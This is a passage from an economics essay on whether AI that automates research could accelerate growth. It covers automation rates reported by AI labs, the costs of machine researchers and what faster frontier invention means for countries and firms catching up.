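Growth explodes only if automation goes faster than this and speeds up as progress does. Automation at a constant pace leads only to steady growth. Even the smallest figure in the table is more than seven times the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for American private business since 1950, and about three times their estimate for the computer industry.

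The condition is less demanding in another way, since machines don't have to take over every task by any particular date. If μ is 0.25, people would still do 18 percent of their original tasks after software became a thousand times as efficient.

If some research tasks always need people, automation eventually stops and growth stops accelerating, though perhaps not for a long time. This rules out a singularity but still allows an enormous boom. Suppose that people must always do 1 percent of the tasks and machines are plentiful in all the others. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, researchers would be as effective as 10,000 times their number working without machines. If σ is 0.3, the multiple is about 720.

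The model covers only the replacement of human thinking. It leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which could stop a growth explosion even if machines took over every research task.

### Automation inside AI companies

AI companies' own figures suggest that automation is now moving at roughly the pace needed for the race. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October without help, up from 23 percent in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The share they failed to complete without help fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, and at that rate it would fall by almost half in a year.

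Anthropic's figure rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so the rest of the work fell from 99 to 74 percent, a rate that would also halve it in a year. If these remaining shares measured the tasks left to people, automation would be fast enough in almost every case in the table.

Data on the tasks that researchers give to AI agents probably don't show whether machines can take over every research task. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and are likely to pick ones that suit the agents. If agents complete a task only half of the time, someone still has to check their work. A two-to-four-hour task is also usually a small part of a project that lasts for months, so someone still has to divide the project into tasks. The data cover only seven months, and the easiest tasks tend to be handed over first.

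OpenAI's success rates for agents ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project takes equal human time on both tasks, one after the other, and each success rate is also the share of that time saved, agents would make the project 2.1 times as fast. Perfect monitoring would increase the speedup to only 2.7 times, while raising the coding success rate to 79 percent would increase it to 4.8 times.

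Google DeepMind's experience looks more like that of a laboratory with weak links. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If those changes took as long as they did before AI, automating the other 12 percent would speed up coding by at most 14 percent. The true gain should be larger because people presumably work faster with AI, but coding is only part of research.

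Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

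The OpenAI and DeepMind reports can both be accurate, because one counts completed tasks and the other measures overall progress. With σ well below 1, the number of completed tasks can rise for a long time before overall progress changes much. Overall progress is the better measure for the growth models, and the evidence on it is much weaker.

### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics comes closest to a field in which machines could do everything, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's Claude settled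 that problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Checking proofs used to be a bottleneck. The classification of finite simple groups, a basic result in algebra, fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company Axiom Math (2026) announced that dozens of AI agents had taken 24 days to turn the whole proof into a form that computers can check. Axiom's staff directed the agents, so people still had a role, but a much smaller one than before.

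These results are strong evidence against the idea that original thinking will always be a human task, but weaker evidence about fields that depend on experiments. Oettl lists three conditions under which AI does best: a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective to train on, and plenty of data or a way to simulate it. Mathematics meets all three, since a proof checker can judge any number of attempts. Drug development has an equally clear objective, but finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years. Agrawal and colleagues draw a similar contrast between biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, where observations that contradict current theory are scarce.

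Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics. His formula shows how large the difference could be. With σ at 0.5 and thinking that costs nothing and takes no time, the gain depends on how much of the budget experiments take today:

| Share of the budget spent on experiments | Largest possible gain |
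|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.2 times |

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If AI chose molecules so well that a quarter of the usual tests gave the same information, the 4-fold gain in the middle row would become 16-fold. AlphaFold did something like this for protein structures by replacing years of laboratory work with seconds of computing. But Benjamin Jones points out that predicting a protein's structure is only one step in designing a drug, and that doing it faster has not sped up the whole process much.

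AI research falls between mathematics and drug development. Its experiments run on computers and often give quick answers, but the large ones are expensive and can take months. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether AI research can speed up without more chips, and neither do Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

An uneven acceleration would also face what Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck", because the economy needs the results of slow fields as well as fast ones. Suppose productivity grows by 20 percent a year in half of the economy and by 2 percent in the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Overall growth starts at 11 percent. As the fast half gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and growth falls to about 6 percent after 13 years and below 4 percent after 26 years.

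Even a much smaller acceleration would raise living standards substantially over time. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times.

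## What idea-producing machines cost

A company uses a machine for a research task only if it is cheaper than a person. Someone also has to keep paying for the machines. At fixed prices, a fixed budget buys the same amount of research every year, while ideas get harder to find.

### The price at which a task changes hands

In the model by Jones and Tonetti, a firm gives a task to a machine when

m/h ≥ r/w

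where m is how much of the task a machine does in an hour, h is how much a person does, r is the hourly price of the machine and w is the hourly wage. A slow machine can still win the task if it is cheap enough.

Suppose a researcher who costs $200 an hour can debug an experiment in three hours, for $600. An AI agent takes six hours, so m/h is 0.5. If the agent costs $150 an hour, r/w is 0.75 and the agent would cost $900, so the researcher does the task. At $50 an hour, r/w is 0.25 and the agent costs $300, so the agent does it. The break-even price for the agent is $100 an hour.

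An unreliable agent has to be much cheaper to be worth using. Suppose the agent fails half the time, and the researcher spends half an hour checking each attempt and redoes failed ones by hand. Trying the agent first saves money only if it costs less than about $33 an hour. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, the limit rises to $63, so an agent that becomes more reliable can take over tasks even if its price stays the same.

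Jones and Tonetti assume that once machines take over a task, it never goes back to people. That assumption seems safer for combine harvesters than for AI agents, because the chips that run agents have other uses. In August 2026, new security rules restricted experiments on OpenAI's Astra models, and the chips assigned to those experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), experiments on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. The opportunity cost of an AI researcher is therefore what its chips could earn elsewhere. If that cost rises faster than wages, some tasks could return to people.

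### One price cut or many

A one-time price cut gives research a boost that fades. Two cases illustrate this, both assuming that machines do all research on a fixed budget and that the difficulty parameter is 3.1, the estimate for the American economy. In the first, the price of machine research falls by 90 percent overnight and stays there. In the second, it keeps falling by 90 percent every 20 years, or about 11 percent a year.

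| Yearly growth of ideas | Start | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenfold price cut | 15% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Tenfold fall every 20 years | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.7% |

Technology is better under the overnight price cut for the first 31 years, and better under the steady price decline after that. In the long run, ideas grow at the growth rate of research input divided by 1 − φ. Research input grows at the growth rate of spending plus the rate at which the price falls.

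Rising spending can replace falling prices, but ordinary economic growth doesn't raise spending fast enough. If research receives a fixed share of output and output grows by 1.5 percent a year, ideas grow by only about 0.5 percent a year at this level of difficulty. Output growth then slows too, unless the population is growing.

### When research leans more on machines

Growth could also rise permanently because machines become a more important part of research. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, argue that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, has this effect. Their model gives fixed shares of capital and labour to research and uses the rest to make goods. Leaving out constants, and with S for researchers as before,

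Y = K^α (AL)^(1 − α)

Ȧ = K^κ S^λ A^φ

Here κ and λ are the weights of capital and researchers in producing ideas. People save a constant fraction of output, and both the population and the number of researchers grow at n. On a steady path, capital grows as fast as output, which by the first equation means at gA + n. The second equation then requires

(1 − φ) gA = κ(gA + n) + λn, so gA = (κ + λ)n/(1 − φ − κ)

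Now suppose that deep learning raises κ and lowers λ by no more than the same amount. The top of the fraction doesn't fall and the bottom shrinks, so ideas grow faster for ever. This happens because investment can respond to better opportunities and population growth can't. (The steady path exists only while κ + φ is below 1.)

To estimate the weights, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 that classified photographs or located objects in them. They compared each model's improvement over earlier ones with the computing power used to train it and the skill of its authors. Skill is hard to observe, so they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records.

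With both tasks combined, 1 percent more computing power was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more skill with about 0.3 percent faster progress. A laboratory that divided its budget in proportion to these effects would spend 34 to 37 percent on computing. In American university science and engineering, equipment usually accounts for 3 to 20 percent of the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that if all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year, about twice the American average of 1.2 percent since 1948.

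The doubling depends on two choices that have little to do with computer vision. One is to keep λ at 0.4, taken from older studies, and raise κ until capital's share of research costs matches the estimates. If the estimated weights go straight into the formula instead, growth is only 1.2 to 1.5 percent. The other is to set φ at 0.5. The table keeps λ at 0.4 and lets the population grow by 1 percent a year, which reproduces their figures:

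| Spillover parameter | Growth when capital is 10% of research costs | Growth when it is 37% |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| φ = 0 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| φ = −2.1 | 0.15% | 0.22% |

Growth rises in every row, as the model predicts, but with φ at −2.1 hardly anyone would notice.

Computing's share at AI companies has since risen well above 37 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model, and another that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues counted only final runs, so they missed most of the computing that such companies now use.

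If all research spent two-thirds of its budget on capital, the formula with φ at 0.5 would give no steady growth rate, because one exists only when capital's share is below 56 percent. With φ at −2.1, growth would be 0.5 percent. But a few companies are a poor guide to the rest of science, and the model treats computing power as equipment for human scientists, even though AI agents now do some of the scientists' own work.

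### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task.

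Imagine a laboratory with 100 human researchers and a fixed number of chips. The chips do as much work on automated tasks as 300 people would, until better software raises that to 3,000. With σ at 0.5 between tasks, and with people and chips assigned where they help most, the laboratory does the work of this many researchers:

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Chips worth 300 people | Chips worth 3,000 people |
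|---|---|---|
| 25% | 171 | 177 |
| 50% | 300 | 387 |
| 75% | 400 | 1,231 |
| 90% | 400 | 2,703 |
| 100% | 400 | 3,100 |

In the middle column, more capable AI stops helping once it can do 75 percent of the tasks. By then the chips are spread over so many tasks that they do each one no faster than people do theirs. Teaching AI another task spreads the chips more thinly, and the workforce stays at 400. Cheaper AI adds workers, much as population growth does in the older growth models, but it achieves almost nothing in the top row because people still do three-quarters of the tasks.

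Software progress on a fixed supply of chips keeps accelerating only if the returns to both efficiency and capability exceed 1. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient at fixed tasks, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has therefore brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, which is barely above the threshold of 1.

The capability returns are 3.45, which is comfortably enough. This estimate uses the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

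Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent. The second result depends on the 60 percent figure, which comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks, mostly in software. If research includes short tasks that AI can't do, such as judging whether a result is interesting, automation will be slower than task lengths suggest.

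The rate at which AI gets cheaper accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. One source in the calibration puts the annual efficiency gain at about 9 percent, and another puts it at more than threefold.

### What AI research costs now

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Better software explains much of the decline. In one estimate that Tadepalli uses, prices for graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (range 1.5 to 6.8), even after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

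AI has started to contribute to these savings. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves OpenAI's models and cut serving costs by 20 percent, so the same budget buys 25 percent more. However, at a 3.2-fold yearly decline, prices fall by 20 percent about every ten weeks.

Cheaper tokens haven't made research cheaper, because researchers use many more of them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's daily AI use cost about $50 in April 2026 and $150 in June. By mid-August it was more than $600. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* put it at $2,400 in November. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users run up costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

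These amounts use list prices, which presumably exceed what OpenAI pays to run its own models. But if the chips could otherwise serve paying customers, the list price is a reasonable measure of what OpenAI gives up. At $2,400 a day, the AI costs $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The researcher costs $1,600 a day at the $200 an hour assumed earlier, so AI would account for 60 percent of the combined cost, excluding experiments.

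High spending on the agents doesn't prove that they are worth the money. The cost rule assumes that whoever chooses between a person and a machine pays for both, but OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for their own tokens. In mid-August, the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and much of that work could have had little value.

### How long spending can outgrow output

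Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or about elevenfold every two years. Research spending can't grow at anything like that rate for long. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent of a country's output and grows tenfold every two years. The time it takes to reach 10 percent of output depends surprisingly little on how fast the economy grows:

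| Growth of output | Time until AI research takes 10% of output |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4.1 years |
| 10% a year | 4.4 years |
| 30% a year | 5.2 years |

Even explosive economic growth would add only about one year, and starting from 0.01 percent would add about two. A single company can keep going for longer if it takes customers from its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't.

Once research stops taking a larger share of output, its budget grows only as fast as the economy, so research can grow rapidly only if prices fall. Prices have been falling partly because research has been growing very fast. If the efficiency returns are close to 1 and research effort grows half as fast, efficiency will eventually improve about half as fast too. At returns of 1.07, machine researchers would only just offset this slowdown.

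Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI research. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, its power costs 15 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would then raise the cost of research by only 5 percent. Getting enough power is harder, because new power plants and grid connections can take years. If the power supply is fixed, the number of AI researchers depends on how much work each watt can do. In tests on three public models, OpenAI's first custom chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was compared with. At best, that would allow 50 to 90 percent more AI researchers on the same power.

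Experiments may be the largest cost, and cheaper AI labour doesn't reduce it directly. Suppose a project spends $100 on AI researchers and $300 on computing for experiments. If AI researchers become ten times cheaper, the total falls from $400 to $310, which is less than a quarter. The cheaper AI researchers may also run more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than the year before. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of its research budget any laboratory spends on running AI researchers, so nobody outside these companies can tell how much a further fall in the price of AI labour would save.

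## How distance to the technological frontier changes the outlook

Models of automated research describe the frontier, but countries such as Portugal and Vietnam mostly buy or copy technology invented elsewhere. AI matters to them partly because it may speed up that invention and partly because it may change how quickly they can copy the results.

### Why catch-up growth fades

An economy behind the technological frontier can grow quickly by copying what the leader has developed, without repeating the leader's failed experiments. As it catches up, it has less left to copy, and eventually it can grow only as fast as the leader invents.

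In the simplest version, F is the technology of the frontier, A is the technology of the follower, and the follower closes a fraction μ of the gap each year:

Ȧ = μ(F − A)

Let a = A/F be the follower's position relative to the frontier. Dividing by A shows that the follower grows at μ(1/a − 1). With μ at 4 percent, a country at 40 percent of the frontier grows by 6 percent a year. At 60 percent of the frontier it grows by 2.7 percent, and at 80 percent by only 1 percent. If the frontier also grows by 1 percent a year, the catching up stops there. In general, with the frontier growing at g, the follower settles at

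a = μ/(μ + g)

Canada seems to have settled at a steady distance behind the United States. In *Innovation-driven growth in a multi-country world*, Gross and Klein (2023) note that Canada's income per person has been about 20 percent lower for many decades.

AI could change either rate, or both:

| What AI speeds up | μ | g | Follower's long-run position | Follower's long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
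| Nothing | 4% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| Invention doubles | 4% | 2% | 67% | 2% |
| Invention and copying both double | 8% | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| Copying doubles | 8% | 1% | 89% | 1% |

The follower's long-run growth rate equals g in every row. Faster copying alone makes the follower 11 percent richer once, and then growth returns to 1 percent. Lasting growth therefore depends on the frontier, where ideas get harder to find.

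A country can fall further behind the frontier and still be richer than it would have been without AI. In the second row, the follower slips from 80 to 67 percent of the frontier, yet after 30 years AI has made it 16 percent richer and the frontier 35 percent richer. However, the model leaves out trade. A country that relies on selling office work abroad could lose income if machines took over that work.

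Countries behind the frontier also invent things that the leaders use. Gross and Klein compare countries to two skaters pulling a sled, each attached to it by a bungee cord. A skater who speeds up moves ahead at first, but then her cord tightens and slows her down. Similarly, a country that becomes much better at research pulls ahead until other countries' ideas are too far behind to help it much. By that logic, if only a few countries use AI for research, it would raise their growth less than if every country did.

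### What it costs to catch up

The simple model treats μ as given, but firms decide how much to spend on adopting foreign technology. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, build a model around that decision. The further behind a country is, the more new technology a firm gets for each dollar, so firms keep catching up until the return has fallen to the interest rate:

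R₀/a^ε = ρ + g

R₀ is the return that adoption would bring if the country were already at the frontier. It is higher where schools and managers are good and where corruption takes less of the profit. The exponent ε measures how quickly the return falls as the country catches up. The interest rate is ρ + g, where ρ measures people's impatience and g is the growth rate. The interest rate rises with growth because people who expect to be richer later need a higher return to save now.

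With the three economists' illustrative numbers, the follower settles at 55 percent of the frontier. If frontier growth doubles from 1.5 to 3 percent, the interest rate rises, which makes adoption less profitable, and the follower slips to 36 percent. If AI also halves the cost of adoption, the follower ends up at 68 percent, above its starting point. A 38 percent cut in that cost would be enough to offset the faster frontier growth. This model is therefore more favorable to followers than the simple one, in which copying had to become twice as fast for the follower to keep up.

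### From copying to inventing

*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) argues that copying and inventing call for different institutions, because picking the most able managers and firms matters more for inventing than for copying. A country far behind the frontier can therefore do well by relying on established firms and investing heavily, even if some managers are mediocre. Closer to the frontier, it does better with younger firms, shorter business relationships and tougher selection.

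Invented numbers can illustrate the switch in the catch-up model. Suppose a country that protects its established firms closes 4 percent of the gap each year and gains another 0.2 percent from its own inventions. If it opens its markets to newcomers instead, it closes only 2 percent of the gap, but its inventions add 0.8 percent.

| Position relative to the frontier | Growth with established firms | Growth with open markets |
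|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 77% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 83% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 91% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

If the frontier grows by 1 percent a year, the country should switch when it reaches about 77 percent of the frontier level, and it then rises to 91 percent. If it never switches, it stops catching up at 83 percent.

Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti show that poor countries may switch out of investment-based growth too early, so investment subsidies or limits on competition can help at first. But these policies may stay in place after they stop helping. In the 2002 working-paper version, firms that profit from them bribe politicians to keep them.

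A faster frontier could lead a country to rely more on copying again. If AI doubles frontier growth to 2 percent but does not help the country in the example, that country falls from 91 to 69 percent of the frontier. At that distance, protecting established firms is again the better strategy.

### Countries that cannot afford the machines

Aghion and colleagues expect something similar on a global scale if only rich countries can afford machines that imitate frontier technology. Rich countries would then put all their researchers to work on new products, while a growing share of researchers in poor countries would have to study what the frontier has already produced. They suggest that countries would increasingly diverge as a result, but this is a conjecture they don't model.

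The conjecture holds only in part in the catch-up model. If frontier growth doubles to 2 percent a year and the machines let a country close 40 percent of its gap each year, a follower that can afford them settles at 95 percent of the frontier. A follower that cannot, and still closes 4 percent a year, settles at 67 percent. The relative gap between the two countries is wide, but it stops widening because both end up growing by 2 percent a year.

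The gap keeps widening only if frontier growth keeps rising or copying keeps slowing. Trammell and Korinek calculated a growth rate of 20 percent for an economy run by machines on scarce land. If the frontier grew at that rate, the follower with μ at 4 percent would settle at 17 percent of the frontier. In a growth explosion, that share would fall towards zero, even as the follower's own growth sped up.

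In one case, a follower's growth can stay below g for good, so the country keeps falling further behind. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson consider a threshold below which a country is too far behind to absorb frontier technology at all, perhaps because too few people have the training. A faster frontier might push more countries below the threshold.

Expensive credit also leaves the follower much further behind the frontier in the model. If firms have to pay 5 percentage points more than the ordinary interest rate to borrow for new technology, the follower in the example settles at 20 percent of the frontier instead of 55 percent.

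The more hopeful view is that AI lowers the cost of copying existing technology. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building trillion-dollar models. What it calls "small AI" can deliver scarce expertise by text message or voice call to people with basic phones. Its examples include medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and help with lesson plans.

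This answers the conjecture well as far as buying the machines goes. A clinic can rent AI over the internet, and prices have been falling fast. Credit still matters for robots, data centres and research. A year's income of $20,000 would pay for only about eight days of the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses.

Cheap technology doesn't always spread. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson show that poorer countries had fewer telegrams per person in 1900, fewer telephones in 1950 and fewer internet users in 2000. Some technology also suits the country that developed it better than the country that adopts it. They cite work by Moscona and Sastry on seeds, which breeders develop to resist local pests. Farmers in regions with different pests are less likely to get the new seeds, and this mismatch may explain up to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. AI designed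 to save on expensive American labour could be a poor fit for countries where labour is cheap. The World Bank says that importing AI tools is not enough, and that countries must adapt them to local languages, data and institutions.

### Who uses AI so far

Microsoft uses anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The first three columns below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last comes from a Chinese news report on the next edition, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

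| Share of people using AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but the ratio has barely moved. The catch-up model uses ratios, so on these figures poorer countries are neither catching up in AI use nor falling much further behind.

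A lack of basics such as digital skills and internet access seems to explain a good part of the gap in AI use between North and South. About 70 percent of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48 percent in the South. If the South matched the North's share, and its skilled people used AI at the same rate as they do now, about 22 percent of its people would have been users in early 2026 instead of 15 percent, closing a little over half of the gap. Electricity is less of a constraint than internet access, since 89 percent of people in the South have electricity but only 66 percent are online.

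Language also affects how widely AI is used. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where AI has little text in the local language to learn from, even after adjusting for income and internet access. In Japan, use grew after models improved in Japanese. The accuracy of OpenAI's models on a standard knowledge test in Japanese rose from about 50 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80 percent with GPT-4o, and later models did well on harder tests. The share of Japanese people using AI then grew by 34 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Japanese developers also uploaded 129 percent more code changes than a year earlier, compared with 78 percent more worldwide. New government policies took effect around the same time, so the models' better Japanese may not explain all of this growth.

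The share of people who use AI doesn't measure how close a country is to the frontier. The United States develops many of the best models but ranked only 21st in AI use in early 2026, at 31 percent, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70 percent. In these figures, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe also counts as much as an engineer who runs a hundred agents.

Computing power is much more concentrated than AI use. The United States and China host 86 percent of the world's data centre capacity, according to Microsoft's earlier report. This concentration matters little to a teacher in Kenya who wants a lesson plan, but it matters a great deal to a country that hopes to run its own AI researchers. For now, AI use will most likely spread widely while AI-driven invention stays in a few places.

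### Firms ahead and firms behind

AI that makes copying easier also changes which firms innovate. Suppose that two equally advanced firms earn $5 million a year each, and that one could earn $10 million by getting ahead of the other. A third firm is behind both and earns nothing, but would earn $5 million if it caught up. Then imitation gets easier, and the profit of each firm that is level with its rivals drops to $1 million.

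| | Gain from getting ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation is hard | $5 million | $5 million |
| Imitation is easier | $9 million | $1 million |

Leading firms have more reason to innovate, since failing to innovate has become so unprofitable. Lagging firms have less reason to try to catch up, because they would gain almost nothing by it. If imitation becomes immediate, firms gain little by getting ahead either.

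Aghion and colleagues expect a little AI-assisted imitation to encourage innovation in industries where copying used to be hard, but a lot of it to discourage innovation. They add that the encouraging effect tends to outweigh the discouraging one in advanced economies, while the reverse may be true in less advanced ones. If so, the same AI tools could widen the gap between countries by changing how much their firms innovate.

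Information technology had a similar double effect. Baslandze (2016), cited by Aghion and colleagues, found that it helped firms learn from each other but also helped them take each other's customers. In the United States, the second effect held back much of the productivity growth that the technology would otherwise have brought.

Lagging firms were already having trouble before today's AI. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson cite a 2021 study by Akcigit and Ates that linked rising market concentration to a weaker spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. In poorer countries, lagging firms often face little pressure to improve. In *Creative Destruction, Distance to Frontier, and Economic Development*, Peters and Zilibotti model economies in which firms far from the frontier rarely displace each other and stay small. They estimate the model with data from India and the United States.

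World Bank surveys of manufacturers in 62 countries fit that description. In high-income countries, surviving firms more than 25 years old are over ten times as large as when they started, while in low-income countries they are about twice as large. Part of the difference may arise because weak firms in rich countries close and drop out of the data. Still, if firms lag because nothing forces them to improve, cheap AI advice won't change much. In India, for example, owners often prefer relatives to outside managers. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson cite an estimate that this preference and other problems with delegating to managers account for 11 percent of the income gap with the United States.

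Leading firms may also try to reveal less to imitators. A patent grants a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Aghion and colleagues suggest that if machines can turn that description into a rival product, inventors may stop patenting and rely on trade secrets. A firm can keep a manufacturing process or software that runs on its own servers secret, but AI could reverse-engineer a product that anyone can buy.

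Widespread secrecy would slow copying even as AI made copying technically easier. With frontier growth at 2 percent, a follower whose copying rate μ fell from 4 to 2 percent would drop from 67 to 50 percent of the frontier. Secrecy would also make research harder to measure. Fort et al. and Growiec et al. both use patents to count new ideas, and patent counts would start to fall just as machines were producing more ideas.

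## How soon more ideas would raise output

A new battery design adds nothing to GDP until a factory builds the battery and somebody buys it. In most models of automated research, however, an idea raises output as soon as someone has it. This simplification matters little over a century, but it matters over the next five to fifteen years, where forecasts disagree sharply. Davidson and Halperin's simulation reaches a singularity within six years, while growth in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075.

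Economists who forecast the near term mostly set new ideas aside. They ask how much cheaper AI makes the work that people already do.

### One formula, two answers

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got about 0.7. The formula multiplies four numbers:

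TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, and the profitable share is the fraction of those tasks worth handing over to AI within the decade. The formula includes the labour share because AI saves on labour, which is only part of a task's cost. The formula is based on a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under that theorem, if a task takes 1 percent of all spending and becomes 20 percent cheaper, the economy can make roughly 0.2 percent more with the same resources.

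The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs. Starting from Acemoglu's numbers and swapping in Aghion and Bunel's one after another gives:

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Yearly gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.07 points |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 0.20 points |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 0.43 points |
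| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.64 points |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.68 points |

The exposed share matters most, but no single input explains the gap. One input is roughly three times as large, another roughly twice and a third roughly one and a half times, so their product is about ten times as large.

Either way, AI raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. In Aghion and Bunel's version, TFP ends up 6.8 percent higher after ten years, and growth then returns to normal unless AI takes on more tasks or gets cheaper at those it already does. The formula leaves out new ideas. If AI helps a chemist write up an experiment, the formula counts the hours saved but not the drug that comes out of the experiment.

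### Adding 0.4 points for new ideas

Aghion now treats the 0.68 percentage points as a minimum. He told a conference in September 2026 that new ideas could add at least another 0.4 points a year to productivity growth (陈, 2026, *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*). That would bring the total to 1.08 points, which may be more than the information technology revolution delivered.

The idea production function can be used to estimate roughly how much extra research the 0.4 points would take. If TFP would grow by 1 percent a year without AI and the difficulty parameter is 3.1, adding 0.4 points a year for ten years would require research effort to jump by half immediately and stay there. If research effort built up gradually, it would have to be nearly twice as high by the tenth year. If every idea took five years to come into use, research effort would have to almost double at once, because only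 discoveries from the first five years would be in use within the decade.

None of this is far-fetched if AI can do a good part of research, but it is a lot to call a minimum when AI has so far taken over research tasks mainly in software and mathematics.

Aghion thinks the 1.08 points depend on competition policy, education and help for workers who change jobs. American productivity grew quickly between 1996 and 2005 as information technology spread and "superstar" firms expanded. Industries then became more concentrated, fewer new firms entered, and productivity growth fell. He already sees similar concentration among the companies that supply AI.

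### Three scenarios for 2030

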